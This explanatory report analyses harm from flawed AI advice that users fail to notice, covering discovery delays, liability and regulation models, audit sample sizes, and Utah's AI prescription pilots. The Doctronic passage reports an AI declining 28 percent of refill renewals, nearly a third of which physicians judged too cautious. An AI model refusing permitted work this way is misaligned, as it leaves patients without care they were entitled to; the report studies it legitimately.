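Flawed advice does harm when a user misses the flaw and acts on it, and the harm can spread to other users until somebody finds the error. Estimates of the recognition rate and the discovery delay can therefore help companies and regulators decide who should check AI advice, when and how often.

### How much harm users miss

The harm from flaws that users miss at first is the product of five numbers:

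harm = N × b × (1 − R) × f × L

N is the number of answers, b is the share that are flawed, and R is the recognition rate. Users follow a share f of the flawed answers they miss, and lose L on average each time they follow one.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 1 percent of them flawed, and users recognise 30 percent of the flaws. They miss 7,000 flawed answers. If they follow three-quarters of those, about the rate people reported in the British trial, and lose $400 each time, the total loss is $2.1 million.

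Halving any one of the last four shares or amounts would halve the harm, but a change in one can affect another. A new model might make half as many errors but present them more convincingly. If the recognition rate fell from 30 to 10 percent as a result, the harm would fall by 36 percent instead of 50.

### Delay and the first complaint

Companies often learn of an error from a complaint, and until then they keep giving the same bad advice. Two hypothetical services each give 1,000 answers a day, and ten of each service's answers repeat the same error. Users follow five of those ten and lose $400 each. One service advises on medicines, and its error causes a rash within a week. The other advises on retirement savings, and its error raises people's Medicare premiums two years later, as the error by Suzy's chatbot did.

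| | Medicines | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers followed each day | 5 | 5 |
| Time until the first complaint | 1 week | 2 years |
| People who have followed the advice by then | 35 | 3,650 |
| Their total loss | $14,000 | $1.46 million |

The services have the same error rate, but about a hundred times as many people follow the bad retirement advice before anyone complains. Many of them will also be too late to undo it. If the chatbot had advised them to claim Social Security early, about half would already have missed the twelve-month deadline for withdrawing the claim.

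The number of people affected grows in proportion to the delay when a bill or letter reveals the flaw on a fixed schedule. If users discover it at random times instead, somebody usually finds it long before the average user does. Let a be the number of people who follow the advice each day, and h the chance that any one of them discovers the flaw on a given day. By the time there is an even chance that somebody has discovered it, the number affected is about

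√(1.39 × a / h)

With five people a day and a daily chance of one in 600, this comes to about 64 people. If discovery is ten times slower, it comes to about 204, roughly three times as many.

However, people who discover a flaw don't always report it. If only one in 20 tells the company, the figure rises from 64 people to about 290. The company also has to take the complaint seriously, which may be harder when it concerns a conversation from two years ago.

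Checking the answers directly avoids the wait. If experts at the retirement service read 50 randomly chosen answers a day and could recognise the error, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding it within six days. By then about 30 people would have followed the advice, instead of 3,650.

### Lawsuits and safety rules

Liability for damages gives companies a reason to prevent errors. It worked well in the laboratory markets for credence goods, but customers there always learned whether the service had solved their problem. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, examined what happens when victims might not sue.

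In his model, a company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) that it causes harm of size h. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of the care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

A company that has only lawsuits to fear minimises a smaller sum:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victim sues, and y is what the company owns, which is the most it can pay. If q is 20 percent and the company is rich enough to pay, it takes only as much care as it would if the harm were a fifth as large.

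For example, suppose that expert review costing $300,000 would prevent $1 million of harm from bad pension advice. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would buy the review. But if 40 percent of victims discover that the advice was bad and half of those sue successfully, the company expects to pay only $200,000, so it saves money by skipping the review.

A regulator can require the review whether or not anyone sues. In Shavell's model, though, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

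Shavell concludes that liability alone is best if every victim sues and companies can pay in full. If some victims don't sue or some companies can't pay in full, the best policy combines liability with a safety standard, which can be lower than it would be without liability. If victims sue very rarely or companies have very little money, liability adds nothing and the regulator should rely on the standard. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) also compares administrative costs, and suggests that serious hazards to health and the environment usually call for direct rules.

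Advice whose flaws stay hidden resembles these hazards because victims can rarely trace the harm to its source. But a uniform rule is a poor fit for a chatbot that gives both recipes and pension advice. Regulators would need to know which kinds of answers are dangerous, and a rule based on tests of one model may be outdated when the company releases the next.

The argument for liability also depends on companies knowing their own risks better than the regulator. A company that relies on complaints doesn't know about the errors its users miss. In an extension of the model, Shavell shows that companies that underestimate a risk take even less care. Both companies and regulators therefore need independent checks of the AI's answers before liability or regulation can work well.

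### Raising damages to make up for missing lawsuits

Courts could restore the incentive by making companies pay more in the cases that reach court. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the victim's loss only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. To offset that chance exactly, a court would divide the harm by the probability of the injurer being held liable. A company with a 20 percent chance of being held liable would pay five times the harm, so its expected bill in the example would return to $1 million.

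The court has to know the probability, which depends on how many victims never discover the flaw. In the Harvard study of negligent injuries, about 1.5 percent of injured patients filed a claim. At that rate, damages would have to be at least 67 times the harm. If a court assumed 20 percent and awarded five times the harm, the company would expect to pay only 7.5 percent of the harm it caused.

The probability that victims win damages also differs between errors. Suppose it is 50 percent for a visible error and 2 percent for a hidden one. If courts multiplied damages by five in both cases, the company would expect to pay two and a half times the harm from the visible error and a tenth of the harm from the hidden one. It would have good reason to fix the errors that users notice and neglect the rest. Raising the multiplier would not help with errors that nobody ever discovers, because no one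 would sue over them.

American law limits such awards too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. According to Sharkey's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (2013), the Court has almost entirely rejected deterrence as the justification for punitive damages, although states keep some freedom to pursue it. These awards may not deter much anyway. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared states with and without punitive damages and found no significant effect on accidents, chemical spills or malpractice injuries.

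A tax on expected harm doesn't depend on victims coming forward. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for the lawsuits that victims don't bring. In the example with a million answers, the expected harm is $2.10 per answer. If lawsuits recovered 20 percent of that, a tax of $1.68 per answer would cover the rest. The government would first have to estimate the harm, probably by having experts grade a sample of the answers and work out what the flawed ones cost.

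People who discover a flaw late may also have lost the right to sue. Many legal systems count the time limit from when the victim discovered the problem, or should have discovered it, but add a final deadline. In England, a person who loses money through negligence can have three years from discovery to sue, but no more than 15 years from the negligent act. A saver who followed bad advice at 63 and found out at 79 would be too late. Utah generally allows malpractice claims for two years after discovery, but no more than four years after the treatment.

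### Matching the check to the error

The right check depends on how soon users notice an error, how much harm it does and whether they can undo it.

| Type of error | Example | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice quickly and can recover | A wrong phone number for a pension office | User reports |
| Users notice late or never | A fund with needlessly high fees | Experts check a random sample |
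| The harm is grave and hard to undo | Advice to stop a vital medicine | A professional approves the advice beforehand |

User reports cost little and work well for errors like a wrong phone number, which the user discovers as soon as she dials. Reports and favourable ratings are both poor guides to hidden errors.

Approving answers beforehand is expensive, but the harm formula shows when it can be worthwhile. If an expert's ten-minute review costs $30, reviewing each answer in the example costs far more than the $2.10 of harm it causes on average. But if a missed flaw costs the user $21,000, about the average loss among widows and widowers in the 2026 Social Security audit, the expected harm rises to about $110 per answer with the same error rate and user behaviour. A reviewer who caught only half of the flaws would then prevent about $55 of harm per answer, which is more than the $30 review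 costs.

Sampling can be worthwhile even when the loss per person is small, because finding an error once can protect everyone who would have received it later. Checking 300 answers at $30 each costs $9,000. The retirement service's error costs its users $2,000 a day, so the checks save users more than they cost if they catch it five days sooner.

Sampling has to happen often enough for users to benefit from the result. An annual audit would come too late for many people who had claimed Social Security early, while an audit every three months would leave most of them time to withdraw their claims, provided the company told them.

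A duty to warn these users would help them recover their losses, but it could discourage companies from looking for errors. A company that has to notify 3,650 people of a mistake, and may then face their lawsuits, might prefer not to know about it. Regulators could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of checks and having outsiders choose the sample.

### How many answers to check

If a share b of the answers contain an error, the chance of meeting none in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − b)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one, the reviewers need

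n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − b)

| Share of answers with the error | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of answers a company needs to check hardly depends on how many its service gives, so a large company needs only slightly more checks than a small one. A rule requiring companies to check a fixed percentage of answers is therefore demanding for large services and weak for small ones.

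These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every flaw. If they catch two out of three flaws, they need 448 checks instead of 299 to catch an error that occurs 1 percent of the time. Companies can measure how many flaws reviewers catch by planting errors in the review queue. Checking more answers won't reveal a flaw that no reviewer recognises.

A random sample of all conversations can also miss the most dangerous subjects. If one question in a thousand is about pensions, a sample of 299 answers has a 26 percent chance of including at least one about pensions. Companies should therefore draw a separate sample for each important subject. If the risk is highest just after a new model comes out, they should also repeat the checks then.

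### Utah's experiments with AI prescriptions

Utah has put several of these ideas into practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI assesses patients' acne and prescribes creams and other skin treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's three-stage plan for checking its prescriptions.

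| Stage | Who checks | When a physician sees a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians review every prescription | Before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case | Usually within a week |
| Afterwards | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Within about a month if it is in the sample, otherwise perhaps never |

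To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The final stage combines a review of side effects, which catches problems that patients notice, with the random sample, which can catch problems they miss.

If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the state could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below about 3 percent. With no errors in 500, the limit would be about 0.6 percent. For n prescriptions without an error, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A rate of 0.6 percent would still mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients, so finding no errors in the early stages couldn't rule out rare dangers.

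The 95 percent target also falls well short of a perfect result. An AI could advance with five disagreements in 100 prescriptions, and its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10 percent. Physicians can disagree over taste as well as errors, so the state needs to know how serious each disagreement was.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. When a physician didn't approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed it, and at least one of the two found it appropriate in 97 percent of cases.

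A second review that covers only the rejected renewals can raise the rate of agreement with the AI but never lower it. Suppose two physicians each rejected 9 percent of renewals at random. Both would reject the same renewal less than 1 percent of the time, so the combined agreement would be over 99 percent, even though each physician alone agreed with the AI on only 91 percent. A fairer test would also give the second physician some of the renewals that the first approved.

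Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28 percent of prescriptions, and physicians considered 31 percent of those refusals too cautious. The company's co-founder said it could adjust the system to approve more. In signal detection terms, that could just lower the threshold for approval. Unless the AI also got better at telling safe renewals from unsafe ones, it would approve more unsafe renewals along with the safe ones.

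About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians were still approving every renewal at that point, so the lack of reports is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Patients may also not report an unsuitable renewal, because it can look like any other refill.

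Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to qualify for the next phase. With 191 drugs on its list, that could have meant little more than one check per drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250. This prevents good results with common drugs from hiding problems with rarer ones.

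The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it set a stricter test for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. A physician checks each of the first 250 requests before the renewal is issued, and more than 98 percent of the AI's decisions must match the physician's. Physicians check the next 1,000 afterwards, when agreement must exceed 99 percent, which allows at most nine disagreements.

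The final stage of the Nolla pilot could be its weakest if few patients sign up. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10 percent sample would give 100 checks a month, and reviewers would probably come across an error that occurs 1 percent of the time within three months. With 100 prescriptions a month, they would make 120 checks in a year and have a 30 percent chance of missing the error. Setting a minimum number of checks would solve this problem.

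Utah also keeps liability in place. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from disclaiming responsibility for medical harm in its terms of service, and patients can still sue. Companies in the programme must carry insurance or set aside money for claims. This deals with Shavell's concern about injurers who can't pay, but it doesn't help patients who never learn that a prescription was wrong.

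As a general rule, the office is less willing to test an AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. If the rule also covered how long an error takes to discover, it would distinguish between errors that do the same damage. Patients can see whether their acne is improving, and Nolla checks in with them every week, so they should notice an ineffective cream fairly soon. If the AI mistook another skin disease for acne, the error could take longer to discover.

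### What other laws cover

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments with warnings suggest that awareness may not be enough to prevent overreliance.

The requirement isn't in force yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for systems used in areas such as credit assessment and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into medical devices and other regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028. A general chatbot asked about a pension or a quarrel will usually fall outside both groups. Article 14 also concerns people who oversee the system professionally,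 and a person asking for advice at home has no such overseer.

Financial rules leave a similar gap. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI. A broker must therefore supervise advice from its own chatbot, but the rules don't cover the general chatbot Suzy asked, because no broker provided it.

American states regulate AI therapy differently. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they can do with personal information. Illinois went further that year and banned AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists can use it for support tasks. Disclosure leaves users to judge the advice themselves, which they often do badly. A ban blocks good advice as well as bad from the services it covers, and people may turn to a general chatbot instead.

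### Objections

Physicians' groups argue that Utah has relaxed human oversight too far. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous.

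Continuous review is less reliable than it sounds, although it would catch some errors that a sample misses, and patients left out of the sample have a real complaint. A physician who approves hundreds of sound prescriptions may start to approve them without much thought, and physicians in the experiments often followed a model's wrong answers. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors independently, together they will miss 16 percent, and more if the same cases mislead both. Regulators could plant errors in the queue to test whether continuous review is worthwhile.

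Checking a few hundred sampled answers on each important subject is cheap for a service with millions of users, although approving answers beforehand costs more than it saves in most cases. A small company would find the sampled checks harder to afford. It could advise on fewer subjects, as Nolla does by treating only acne, or share the cost of an outside auditor with other companies.

Another objection is that adults should be free to take advice from whomever they like. Sampling preserves that freedom because users still get their answers at once. Requiring approval beforehand would restrict it, and so needs a stronger justification, such as harm that the user can neither foresee nor undo. A clear label on unreviewed advice would interfere less, but labels are weak protection, because investors who knew that a bank had provided their chatbot followed its advice about as often as those who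 didn't.

The most serious objection concerns people who have no affordable professional to ask. The Utah office estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and its director told KSL that the state has long waits and high prices (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Nolla charges $4.99 a month. For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, an AI that is right 99 times out of 100 may be a great improvement.

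Suppose that users follow three-quarters of the 990,000 sound answers in the earlier example and gain $20 from each. Their total gain is about $14.9 million, seven times the harm from the flaws they miss. Closing the service would therefore leave them much worse off, and a rule that every answer must wait for an expert might do the same.

But the same people have the most to gain from sampling. Someone who can't afford a financial planner may never hear of a chatbot's mistake that a planner might catch at a yearly meeting. Nolla's patients can message a physician at no extra cost, which helps those who suspect that something is wrong, but the rest depend on somebody else checking their prescription.
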